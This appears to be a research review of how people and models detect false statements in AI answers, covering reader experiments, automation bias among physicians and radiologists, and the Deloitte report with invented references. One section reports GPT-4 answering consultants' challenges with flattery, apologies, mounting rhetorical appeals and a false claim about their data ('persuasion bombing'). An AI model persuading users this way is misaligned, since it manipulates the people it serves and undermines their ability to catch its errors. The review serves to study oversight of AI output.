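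*LongNovel* (2026) tested how well more recent models check summaries of novels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best at finding false events, catching 79% of them, and GPT-5.2 was best at finding wrong numbers, catching 83%. Errors about time and cause tended to be the hardest for all the models, so an automated check, like a human one, could miss a false claim that a railway doubled a town's population. Most of the models also checked less accurately when the summary came before the novel in the request, so anyone using a model as a checker should put the source first.

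## Do ordinary readers notice false statements?

Ordinary readers usually rate true AI answers above false ones but accept many of the false ones, especially when the error is subtle. Most of the evidence comes from volunteers on online panels who judged short answers about subjects they knew little about.

### Subtle and obvious falsehoods

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer 54 general-knowledge questions truthfully and then write two false versions of each answer: a minor hallucination, which subtly changed details, and a major hallucination, which contained conspicuous inventions. For a question about the sun's color when viewed from space, the true answer was white and the minor hallucination was pale violet. In the major hallucination, space agencies were keeping the color secret, but recent revelations suggested it was neon green.

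Each of 419 American adults rated 18 answers from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Six answers were accurate, six contained minor hallucinations and six contained major ones. For about half of the participants, every answer carried a warning that it might contain inaccurate information. Participants who saw no warning detected 25% of the minor hallucinations and 48% of the major ones. The warning raised these rates to 32% and 57%. The rates depend on which ratings count as detection. If 1 and 2 count, for example, someone rating at random would detect 40% of hallucinations.

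The warning did not make people more suspicious of true answers, a common worry about general disclaimers, but it had no significant effect on how often they clicked "like" or "share" on false ones.

When participants explained why they judged an answer to be a hallucination, 71% mentioned claims that could not be verified, 58% logical errors and 58% a lack of common sense. The last two reasons would not help a reader find a wrong date in a biography, because such an error is neither illogical nor contrary to common sense.

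An old model wrote the false statements in this experiment on request. Errors that a model makes unprompted may be easier or harder to spot.

### Search results help, but only partly

Readers with access to evidence should do better. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated the rating task with 560 people and answers from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. Each person rated nine answers. One group saw only the answers, another also saw the top three Google results for each question, and a third had to run a search and upload a screenshot of the results.

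These are the average accuracy ratings from both experiments:

| Experiment and condition | True answer | Minor hallucination | Major hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning experiment, no warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| Warning experiment, warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |
| Search experiment, no results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Search experiment, results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Search experiment, own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

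Search results roughly doubled the gap in scores between true answers and minor hallucinations, from 0.32 points without them to 0.62 with supplied results and 0.74 when readers did their own search. Minor hallucinations still scored well above the midpoint of 3, although about 91% of the result sets contained a correct answer. Many readers apparently had the right information in front of them but didn't conclude that the AI answer was wrong.

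Supplied search results helped readers spot false answers as much as searching for themselves did. Only people who did their own searches rated true answers higher, and they were also the most confident in their judgements. All three groups were least confident about minor hallucinations, so readers seem to have sensed that these were difficult to judge.

Readers who scored higher on a short questionnaire about enjoying analytical thinking gave lower ratings to major hallucinations, but not to minor ones. They were still more confident throughout.

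Without search results, both kinds of false answer scored about 0.4 points higher than in the earlier experiment without a warning. This may be because newer models write more convincing falsehoods, but the instructions to the models and the participants also changed.

People do much better when the evidence is simple and fresh in their minds. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people a photograph for six seconds, then a one-sentence description, one word at a time. They correctly judged 84% of the 120 sentences. The accuracy figures for the different types of error imply that participants caught about 88% of the false sentences and wrongly rejected about 20% of the true ones.

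The researchers also recorded brain activity. Wrong words that participants caught produced stronger early responses, of a kind associated with attention, than those they missed. This suggests that people often miss an error because they don't notice anything odd, not because they consider it and accept it. Attention probably matters even more in a long answer, where readers don't see the words one at a time and have more than a single sentence to read.

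### A contradiction inside the answer

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that a visible sign helps. The researchers first watched 16 people think aloud as they each used ChatGPT to answer three questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants accepted it in nine. Their confidence in those nine averaged 6.15 out of 7, compared with 5.97 when they accepted a correct answer.

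Some participants noticed when ChatGPT contradicted itself. One was trying to find out whether Tesla introduced its first car before or after Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT first dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant spent three more rounds checking the individual facts and reached the right answer.

Asking ChatGPT follow-up questions was less useful. Participants went through the questions again after seeing examples of follow-up requests, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, but became more confident in 19 and less confident in eight.

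For the controlled experiment, Kim and colleagues took 12 difficult questions, each with two possible answers, from two children's books of surprising facts. For each question, they had ChatGPT explain the right answer and the wrong one in no more than 180 words. Each of 308 participants saw eight answers, supposedly from a system called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, half had an explanation, and half had links to three relevant web pages.

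In the table below, a rejection means that the participant's answer differed from Theta's. The first column of figures is therefore the hit rate, and the second is the false alarm rate.

| What participants saw | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and sources | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| All three | 23.1% | 20.1% |

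In the first two rows, participants rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. This happened because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often looked more plausible. The hit rates would probably be higher for ordinary questions, but the rows can still be compared. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, while sources made them less likely to accept wrong ones.

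Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share just under half. Another stated that skin has a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for the lungs. The third stated that the platypus is the only mammal that does not give birth to live young, then mentioned echidnas as another.

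Participants rejected 30.3% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 16.7% of those with consistent ones. This is a substantial improvement, but even when the explanation contradicted the answer, participants still accepted it about 70% of the time. They also rejected 26.8% of the wrong answers that had no explanation, and the difference between that and 30.3% could easily be due to chance. The contradiction may therefore have done little more than cancel the persuasive effect of having an explanation.

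Kim and colleagues found these contradictions in the generated text rather than inserting them, so the comparison is between different questions. People may have been more inclined to doubt the claims about Brazil, skin and mammals even without the contradictions. A stricter test would compare the same wrong answer with and without the contradiction.

None of the 12 explanations for right answers contradicted itself. As a warning sign, a contradiction had a hit rate of 25% and a false alarm rate of zero, though these figures come from only 24 texts. Contradictions could be valuable to readers who notice them. Kim and colleagues expected most people to be able to notice them in such short texts, but warn that the benefit may disappear in a long or technical answer. For example, readers can easily compare two incompatible population figures in one paragraph, but not when the figures are ten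 pages apart.

Sources were of limited help because most people didn't open them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When the AI's answer was wrong, participants who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so clicking may not explain the whole difference.

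### Longer explanations raise confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer answers made people more confident in them, but no better at telling whether they were correct.

In one study, 301 participants estimated the probability that a model's answer was correct. Some judged multiple-choice answers from GPT-3.5 or PaLM2, an older Google model, and others judged trivia answers from a version of GPT-4o. The researchers used the AUC to measure how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. When participants saw the models' usual explanations, the average AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60, not far above the chance level of 0.5. The models' internal probabilities did better, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78.

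A second experiment, with 179 of the participants, used explanations of three lengths. The median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 for short ones, depending on the model. The shortest version was a single sentence of about nine words, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Participants were more confident with short explanations than with the single sentence, and most confident with long ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the single sentence, and the statistical analysis favored no difference between the two by about four to one.

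Both values are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the researchers varied how certain the answer sounded without regard to whether it was right. Participants put much less trust in answers that began with "I am not sure". When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so readers can evidently use an expression of doubt if it is accurate.

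The multiple-choice participants also had to answer the questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. Doubting an answer doesn't help much if the reader lacks the knowledge to correct it, and these participants had only the explanation to work from.

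People may describe their reaction to length differently. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), nearly a fifth of students' comments about how they recognize hallucinations mentioned answers that were too long, too detailed, too general or off topic. One student cited "over explaining something simple, using big words to make it seem intelligent". Just under half of the comments mentioned inconsistent, illogical or unexpected answers.

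The students described what they believe they do, and nobody tested whether they would catch an error this way. Their comments do not necessarily conflict with the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, since a 100-word explanation is not overly long. Length might reassure people up to a point and then make them suspicious, but neither source tested answers long enough to find that point.

### Fifteen answers in three lengths

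Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly studied length and error detection in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*. They recruited 24 people who worked in fields such as finance, healthcare and public administration. The task did not involve the participants' own work, so the results are only limited evidence of how professionals check documents in their own field.

Each participant judged 15 answers that GPT-5 had written to questions adapted from the Watson–Glaser test, a standard test of critical thinking. Each answer consisted of a step-by-step analysis and a final yes or no. Eight were correct, and seven contained a planted error. The researchers sorted the answers into short, medium and long thirds and estimated how often people judged them correctly:

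| Length | Wrong answers rejected | 95% interval | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 13–42% | 29% |
| Medium | 54% | 36–71% | 19% |
| Long | 31% | 17–49% | 21% |

With short answers, people rejected right ones (the false alarm rate in the last column) about as often as wrong ones, so they could not tell the two apart. They did far better with medium answers and somewhat better than chance with long ones.

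Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium length may be a "sweet spot", giving readers enough reasoning to examine without overwhelming them. The data are too limited to establish this. With seven wrong answers split across three lengths, each length had just over two questions on average, so a single easy question could have produced the peak at medium length. The intervals for medium and long answers also overlap considerably. The statistical model allowed for differences between questions but not between participants, which may have made the intervals too narrow.

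Answer length also depended on the question. GPT-5 wrote only one answer to each question, and the researchers classified the answers by word count, so they did not compare short and long answers to the same question. Answers to questions that need a longer analysis may be harder to judge for reasons other than length.

The shortest answers had 42 words and even the "long" ones had at most 150, which is short for a research report or a book summary. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well readers notice false statements in a 1,500-word answer.

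The researchers planted errors by changing only the final conclusion and leaving the analysis intact. For example, one question asks whether an argument about free speech in modern democracies depends on an assumption about its history, and the analysis correctly explains that it does not. Planting an error here would mean changing the conclusion to say that it does. A careful reader could catch this without knowing the subject, because the last line would contradict the paragraph before it.

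Some participants noticed, and one remarked on "a switch at the end". But people accepted the wrong conclusion in most cases with short or long answers. An early look at their written comments suggests that they often trusted the analysis and then deferred to the conclusion without checking whether it followed. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, most people also followed the stated answer when given contradictory explanations.

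### Students marking a flawed answer

In *Distinguishing Fact from Fiction*, Dang and Nguyen studied 211 second-year economics and management students at a British business school who had to evaluate an AI-generated answer as part of an assessment. These students had more to lose by accepting a wrong answer than volunteers in an online experiment do, but only 20% identified the factual error.

The researchers report in Innovation News Network's *Are we prepared for the looming shadow of AI hallucination?* that the task was part of a question worth 15% of the grade, which gave students a reason to be careful. The students also had some training in the subject and were instructed to judge the econometrics in the answer and ignore its style.

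This makes the low hit rate more worrying than similar figures from online panels. But it comes from a single technical error, and students might have noticed a more obvious mistake at a very different rate. The hit rate also doesn't measure how many students would have found fault with a sound answer.

### Are late errors harder to catch?

None of the experiments described here moved the same error to different positions in a text, and none used a long AI answer. They cannot show whether readers miss late errors more often than early ones.

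The experiment by Friedman and colleagues cannot show whether an error's position affects how often readers notice it, because all its errors came at the end, with none at the beginning or in the middle for comparison. The conclusion is also the most prominent part of a short answer, so noticing a wrong verdict there is different from noticing an invented name on the last page of a report, which a tired reader may skim.

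Readers may be less likely to notice a false statement late in a long text, because their attention may fall as they read and 20 pages of sound text may lead them to trust the 21st. It may also be easier to notice, because someone who has read the whole text has more to compare it with and may remember the ending best.

A suitable experiment would place the same false statement in the first, middle or last part of an otherwise identical answer of several thousand words, and include versions without it to measure false alarms. It would also have to record reading time, because people who never reach the last page cannot catch an error there. The number of judgements needed at each position is approximately

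n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates to be compared. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. To distinguish a hit rate of 40% from one of 30%, n is about 350. Friedman and colleagues had 168 judgements of wrong answers in total, or an average of 56 per length.

Even a strong position effect might matter less than the low hit rate overall. In the long summaries that Yang and colleagues studied, about 26% of the unsupported facts were in the last fifth. Suppose that readers catch 30% of errors in the first four fifths of such a summary but only 15% in the last. Their overall hit rate is then

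0.74 × 30% + 0.26 × 15% ≈ 26%

compared with 30% if they read the ending as carefully as the rest. Paying more attention to the ending would therefore help only a little.

The hit rates from short answers may also not apply to long ones. The participants knew they were judging accuracy, which an ordinary reader may not be thinking about. They also gave one verdict per answer, whereas a reviewer of a long answer has to find the few facts that are wrong. At the density that Min and colleagues found in ChatGPT's biographies, a 1,000-word answer contains more than 200 atomic facts. Both differences suggest that casual readers of long answers will do worse. Readers who can look things up, which several of the experiments prohibited, may do better.

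The experiments also did not test whether a repetition loop or a sudden change of subject, two of the most visible signs of drift, makes people check the rest of an answer more carefully. Readers would surely notice a page of identical sentences, but they might delete it and trust the rest.

### What "human-checked" can mean

When researchers report that software accurately detects unsupported facts in long answers, they have usually compared its results with people's judgements. Ordinary readers often miss false statements, which is a reason to ask who made those judgements and how.

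Papers that use people to evaluate free-form text from language models often omit details that would help others interpret or repeat the evaluation. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) checked 284 such papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 for 20 of these details. The researchers would expect most papers to include 15 or 16, but the median was seven. Only five papers had more than 13, and none had all 20.

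| Detail | Papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Number of texts or items judged | 85% |
| Number of annotators | 77% |
| Guidelines given to annotators | about 50% |
| Agreement between annotators | 46% |
| How disagreements were settled | about 30% |
| Any procedure to ensure quality | 22% |
| Limitations of the evaluation | 19% |
| Removal of low-quality judgements | 6% |

These percentages are generous, because a paper got credit for any information about an item, however incomplete. When a detail is missing, the researchers may still have done the step, but readers can't judge how far to trust the result.

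The evaluations were often small. Among papers that gave the numbers, the median sample was 170 items and the most common number of annotators was three. No paper used a calculation like the one above to decide how many judgements it needed. Of the papers that described their annotators, half used people they called experts in the field, 31% used students, and 13% used the paper's own authors. Authors know their subject, but the result they hope for may influence their judgements.

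High agreement between annotators is less reassuring than it looks. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two annotators each mark 90% of statements as sound. If they did so at random, they would agree on 82% of them, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. An observed agreement of 89% then gives a kappa of only 0.39. Even perfect agreement would not prove that the annotators were right, because both could overlook the same invented date.

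Mei and colleagues report their annotators' agreement on yes-or-no questions as 81% in one part of the paper and 73% in another. Their broad conclusion does not depend on the difference, but a reader can't tell which figure is correct.

Human evaluation is also becoming less common in research on free-form text. At ACL, the field's main annual conference, about 66% of papers on such text used it in 2023 and about 44% in 2025, according to counts that rely on automatic classification. Many researchers now have a language model judge the text, and some use people to check whether that judge is reliable. If both the people and the model miss an error, their agreement counts as evidence that the model is reliable.

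## Do professionals catch errors in AI drafts?

Professionals miss many errors in AI drafts, especially plausible ones that take effort to check. They should still catch more than the volunteers on online panels, because they know their field and are responsible for the documents they sign.

### Doctors editing replies to patients

Some health systems use AI to draft replies to patients' online portal messages, and a doctor then edits and sends them. In a simulation, Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians' edits removed errors from such drafts. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated draft. Four of the drafts contained errors.

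Medical Economics reports that all but one of the physicians sent at least one reply that still contained an error, and that some of the errors had serious safety implications.

Physicians could have caught nearly half of the errors even though only one in 20 caught all four. If a physician catches each error independently with probability h, the chance of catching all four is h⁴, and h⁴ = 0.05 gives an h of about 0.47.

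By the same calculation, reviewers are unlikely to remove every error from a long answer that contains many. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors has a 66% chance of removing them all from a text with four, a 35% chance with ten and a 12% chance with 20.

Doctors appear more cautious with these drafts at work. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined 11 months of records from 75 healthcare professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The share rose from 12% to 20% as the health system improved its instructions to the model.

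This is partly reassuring, because an unused draft cannot mislead a patient, but it is weak evidence that doctors catch errors. They may have ignored drafts for other reasons, such as length, since the drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies. The New York software also drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. Even a heavily edited draft can still contain an error, for example if the doctor changes the tone but misses a wrong dose.

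### Physicians given a wrong diagnosis

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated suggestion over one's own checking or judgement. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* measured it in 44 physicians in a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically.

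Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half of the physicians had error-free recommendations, while the other half had recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician. Three other physicians, who did not know which group each answer came from, then scored the reasoning based on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

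| Measure | Correct advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3–19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0–26.6) |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the second group also received correct advice in three cases. Suppose that both groups did equally well when the advice was correct. The second group's first-choice accuracy a in the three flawed cases then follows from

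(90.5 + a) / 2 = 76.1

which gives a = 61.7%. The physicians would have reached the right diagnosis in about six out of ten cases despite wrong advice. That is some of the better evidence that professionals can resist a model's errors, but it also means that they were wrong in nearly four cases out of ten, compared with about one in ten when the advice was correct.

Automation bias may not explain the whole difference, because the comparison group received correct advice rather than no advice. A physician who could not diagnose a case alone would get it right in the comparison group, but would get it wrong in the other group even after ignoring the model. That error would look like harm from the wrong recommendation. A third group working without the model would have separated the harm of wrong advice from the benefit of correct advice.

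The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered diagnostic accuracy significantly below baseline.

The trial was also small. Its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 enrolled participants, six more than the results cover.

It would be easy to conclude that the 20 hours of training failed, but the trial cannot show this because every participant had the training. Let T stand for the scores of trained physicians and U for those of untrained ones, each with correct or wrong advice. The protection that training provides is

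(U with correct advice − U with wrong advice) − (T with correct advice − T with wrong advice)

The trial measured only the loss among trained physicians, which was 14 points. If untrained physicians would have lost 30 points, the training more than halved the loss. If they would have lost 14, it made no difference, and if 10, it increased the loss, perhaps by encouraging physicians to rely on the model. Physicians in the trial remained vulnerable to the model's errors even with this much training.

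*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested case-by-case warnings in a follow-up trial. In the trial, 72 trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each case, this group saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light, both based on the average of ratings from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher on reasoning than the group without the cues.

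This is encouraging, but the 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be small. The physicians saw both cues together, so there is no way to tell how much each contributed. A rating from other models also won't warn anyone when those models make the same mistake.

### How much experience helps

More experienced specialists are better at resisting wrong suggestions, but they still follow some of them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a category for each image, but the researchers had simulated the product. They made the first ten suggestions correct so that it would seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were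 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists had nearly the same results when the suggestions were right. A manager who judged reviewers by their results with a usually reliable system could easily conclude that experience adds little, and would discover otherwise only when the system failed. But even the most experienced radiologists chose the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

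These were single ratings of images, so the percentages don't carry over to documents. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates on Clinical Decision-Making in Breast Imaging* is a little closer to document review, since its cases were written descriptions and a language model produced the risk estimates. It compared automation bias at two levels of radiological training and reports an odds ratio of 0.09 in favor of more training. If the less trained doctors followed a misleading estimate half of the time, this ratio would mean that the more trained doctors did so about 8% of the time. The size of the effect is very uncertain because the study included only 20 residents, and according to the paper, the findings need confirmation in larger groups.

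*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports more generally that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer to the software more as its output becomes harder to verify.

Expertise helps people catch some errors but not others, partly because some are harder to check. Experts notice a false statement when it conflicts with something they know. A cardiologist would probably stop at a dose ten times the usual one. The same cardiologist might miss an invented reference to a 2021 article on that drug by a well-known researcher. If the title is suitable and the journal is real, nothing in the reference conflicts with what the cardiologist knows.

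An unfamiliar reference is only a weak warning sign, because no expert has read everything. Suppose that 5% of the references in a draft are invented, and that the reviewer knows 60% of the real ones. The chance that an unfamiliar reference is invented is then

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.40) ≈ 12%

About seven out of eight unfamiliar references are real, so experts have good reason not to be suspicious when they don't recognise one. Checking a library catalogue is far more informative and requires almost no expertise.

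*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes how people come to skip such checks. Evaluators assessed answers from several unnamed models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features, and fluent text with plausible citations hid deeper errors. They also confused different qualities, such as correctness and relevance. Both the tasks and the scoring method changed each round, so density may not be the only reason the evaluators' judgement got worse.

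### Deloitte's invented references

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, which the government uses to penalise welfare recipients who do not meet their obligations. Deloitte's final report is dated July 4, 2025. Seven weeks later, a journalist asked the department about works cited in the report that did not seem to exist. DEWR's *Documents released under FOI* (2025) contains the enquiry and the correspondence that followed.

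| What Deloitte's report contained | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| A 2021 book by Lisa Burton Crawford on administrative justice and Centrelink, the welfare agency, cited on five pages | Crawford confirmed that it did not exist |
| A second 2021 book by Crawford, on administrative discretion | Crawford confirmed that it did not exist |
| A 2012 article by Carolyn Adams in a law journal | The journalist could find no sign of it |
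| An article by Terry Carney in the *Journal of Social Security Law* | The article was real, but the title was wrong and the report used it to support an unrelated point |
| A summary of *Amato*, a Federal Court case about welfare debts | It contained errors |

Region, a Canberra news site, reports that the *Amato* material included an invented quotation from the judgment.

The false references were convincing. Crawford had written a real book about the rule of law and the Australian constitution, and had published blog posts with titles similar to those of the invented books. The references also included page ranges, such as 47–9.

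Chris Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the problem. According to Cyber Daily, he found more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to his colleagues, and the *Australian Financial Review* was the first to report the story. Rudge was in an unusual position. Most experts know only some of the publications in their field, but someone who knows everything a colleague has written can be almost certain that an unfamiliar book under that colleague's name is invented. In the calculation above, the chance that an unfamiliar reference is invented rises from 12% to 100% if the reviewer knows all of the real references.

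The Carney reference would have been harder to catch by looking it up, because the author, journal, year and issue were all correct and a quick search would have found a real article. According to the journalist's enquiry, Deloitte cited it to support designing the system in separate modules, whereas the article argues against attaching excessive conditions to welfare.

DEWR had agreed that Deloitte could use AI tools to analyse computer code. Deloitte later told the Department of Finance that it had also used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a legal case, and that the tools had probably contributed to the errors. DEWR objected that Deloitte had never told it this, and had said only that some citations and references were poorly transcribed. Deloitte's letter, however, claimed that DEWR knew the cause.

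On September 8, DEWR demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587.11, which is about 22% of the A$440,000 fee given in news reports. After a review led by its Chief Risk Officer, Deloitte supplied corrected documents on September 26. It had fixed the references, rewritten the *Amato* summary and added a statement about the agreed use of AI. It stood by all of its findings and recommendations.

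Although the invented references do not prove the recommendations wrong, they make them harder to evaluate, because a reader cannot check a legal argument against a book that does not exist. Deloitte described the AI tasks as related to publishing, and people who think of citations as formatting may check them less carefully than findings. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* mentions research from March 2026 that points to a similar problem in service work, where people failed to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

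### Why incidents cannot give a miss rate

The Deloitte case proves that a serious error can get past a large firm and its client, but it does not show how often this happens. Suppose that reviewers catch C errors before publication and miss the rest, of which E later come to light and U never do. The miss rate is

(E + U) / (C + E + U)

News reports reveal only some of the errors that professionals miss in AI drafts. Firms rarely announce the errors they caught, and nobody can count those that remain undiscovered. If 20 missed errors come to light, professionals could have missed 2% of all errors (if they caught 980 and none remain undiscovered) or 90% (if they caught 20 and 160 remain undiscovered).

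Published incidents are also a biased sample of the errors professionals miss. A journalist can prove in a day that a book does not exist, especially if its supposed author confirms it. A subtle misreading of a court judgment is much harder to prove, so it is less likely to become news even if it does more damage.

Oliveira and colleagues cite work by Fletcher and Verckist, who found at least one significant problem in 45% of AI answers, and they credit journalists with discovering misquoted and fabricated sources. This shows that professionals can find many errors when that is their task, but calculating their hit rate would also require knowing how many they missed. Experiments with planted errors are useful because researchers know in advance which errors there are to find.

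### Consultants who challenged the model

A reviewer who suspects an error may ask the model about it. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, the paper by Kate Kellogg, Steven Randazzo and colleagues behind the Axios account, examines what happened when management consultants did this. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, reports that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 Boston Consulting Group employees, who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts the number of consultants at 244. The larger figure may include people who never challenged the model, but neither Walsh nor Stackpole explains the difference.

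When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically replied with more statistics supporting it. When they questioned it further, its replies contained apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. If the consultants persisted, the replies combined a wider range of appeals to credibility, logic and emotion. One reply apologised for the confusion and then suggested the consultant had provided no financial data. The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing".

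The behaviour does not require a motive, although its name suggests one. GPT-4 generated each reply from a conversation that already contained its recommendation, so it was likely to produce text consistent with that recommendation. The researchers also point to training that made the model engaging to use.

The study is a good reason not to treat a model's confident defence of an answer as confirmation. It does not show that every defended answer was wrong, since a model should also defend a correct answer when questioned. It would be useful to challenge right and wrong answers in the same way and compare the replies. If they were equally firm, firmness would not help reviewers tell which answers were right. The study also involved only GPT-4, and newer models may respond differently.

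An admission of error is not much more informative, because a chatbot may agree that it was wrong and then make another mistake, as Axios notes. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with ordinary users, follow-up questions rarely changed people's final answers but often made people more confident. Kellogg and her colleagues therefore recommend checking facts outside the chat, which in their experiment would have meant going back to the company's figures.

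Professionals seem to do better when they have their own record to compare with the draft. Axios describes a study at Yale in which first-year medical students revised their own clinical notes using AI-generated drafts. The drafts often left out important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted, but the students' notes generally stayed as good as before. The students were not yet professionals, but they had already written their own notes, so they didn't need the AI draft to know what the patient had told them.

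## Does training improve detection?

Training can teach people where a language model tends to fail, and practice makes some people better at recognising machine-written text. There is much less evidence that either helps them find errors in a long answer. In the trial in Pakistan, physicians with 20 hours of AI training still followed many wrong recommendations, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

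### Teaching people where a model fails

In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues tested whether it helps to teach people which kinds of question a model often gets wrong. Their software grouped similar questions that the model had failed on and described each group in words. The descriptions became guidelines, which might advise people not to use the model for linear equations, for example. After learning such guidelines, people classified images more accurately with help from an image-recognition model, but they did no better when GPT-3.5 helped them with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

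Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for the reason. One possibility was that the model's errors had no pattern worth teaching. To test this, they defined two measures. If W is the set of questions the model gets wrong, C the set it gets right, and G the set that fits a pattern, then

coverage = |G ∩ W| / |W|

error ratio = |G ∩ W| / |G ∩ C|

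Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio compares wrong answers with right ones within the pattern.

Suppose a model gets 100 questions wrong and 400 right, and a pattern fits 30 of the wrong ones and 45 of the right ones. The pattern's coverage is 30%, which is also its hit rate when it is taught as a warning sign. Its error ratio is 30/45, or about 0.67. Its false alarm rate is 45/400, or about 11%, and the model gets 40% of the flagged questions wrong.

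Stringham and colleagues considered a pattern worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, which means that the model gets at least one in three of the questions that fit the pattern wrong. For GPT-3.5, every mathematics subject in MMLU qualified, as did five skills in MathCAMPS, a collection of school mathematics problems. Those five skills accounted for 37.6% of its errors there. For GPT-4o, only one MathCAMPS skill qualified, and it accounted for 11.2% of the model's errors, so someone who learned this pattern and applied it perfectly would still miss the rest. A lower threshold would cover more of a good model's errors, but it would also flag more correct answers.

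The automatic descriptions were a weaker point. Another model rated, from 1 to 5, how well they matched the known patterns. The 2023 method never averaged more than 3.25 on any set of questions. Showing GPT-4o the failed questions and asking what they had in common usually worked better, with averages as high as 4.47. Vague descriptions may therefore be part of why the original training did not help.

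### Better predictions without better answers

Stringham and colleagues then tested the training with a different measure of success. They recruited 20 people, all doctoral students in language processing or their friends. For each of 20 MMLU questions, participants said whether they would use the model, would not use it or were uncertain. After learning the guidelines from the 2023 study and practising with feedback, they judged the same questions again.

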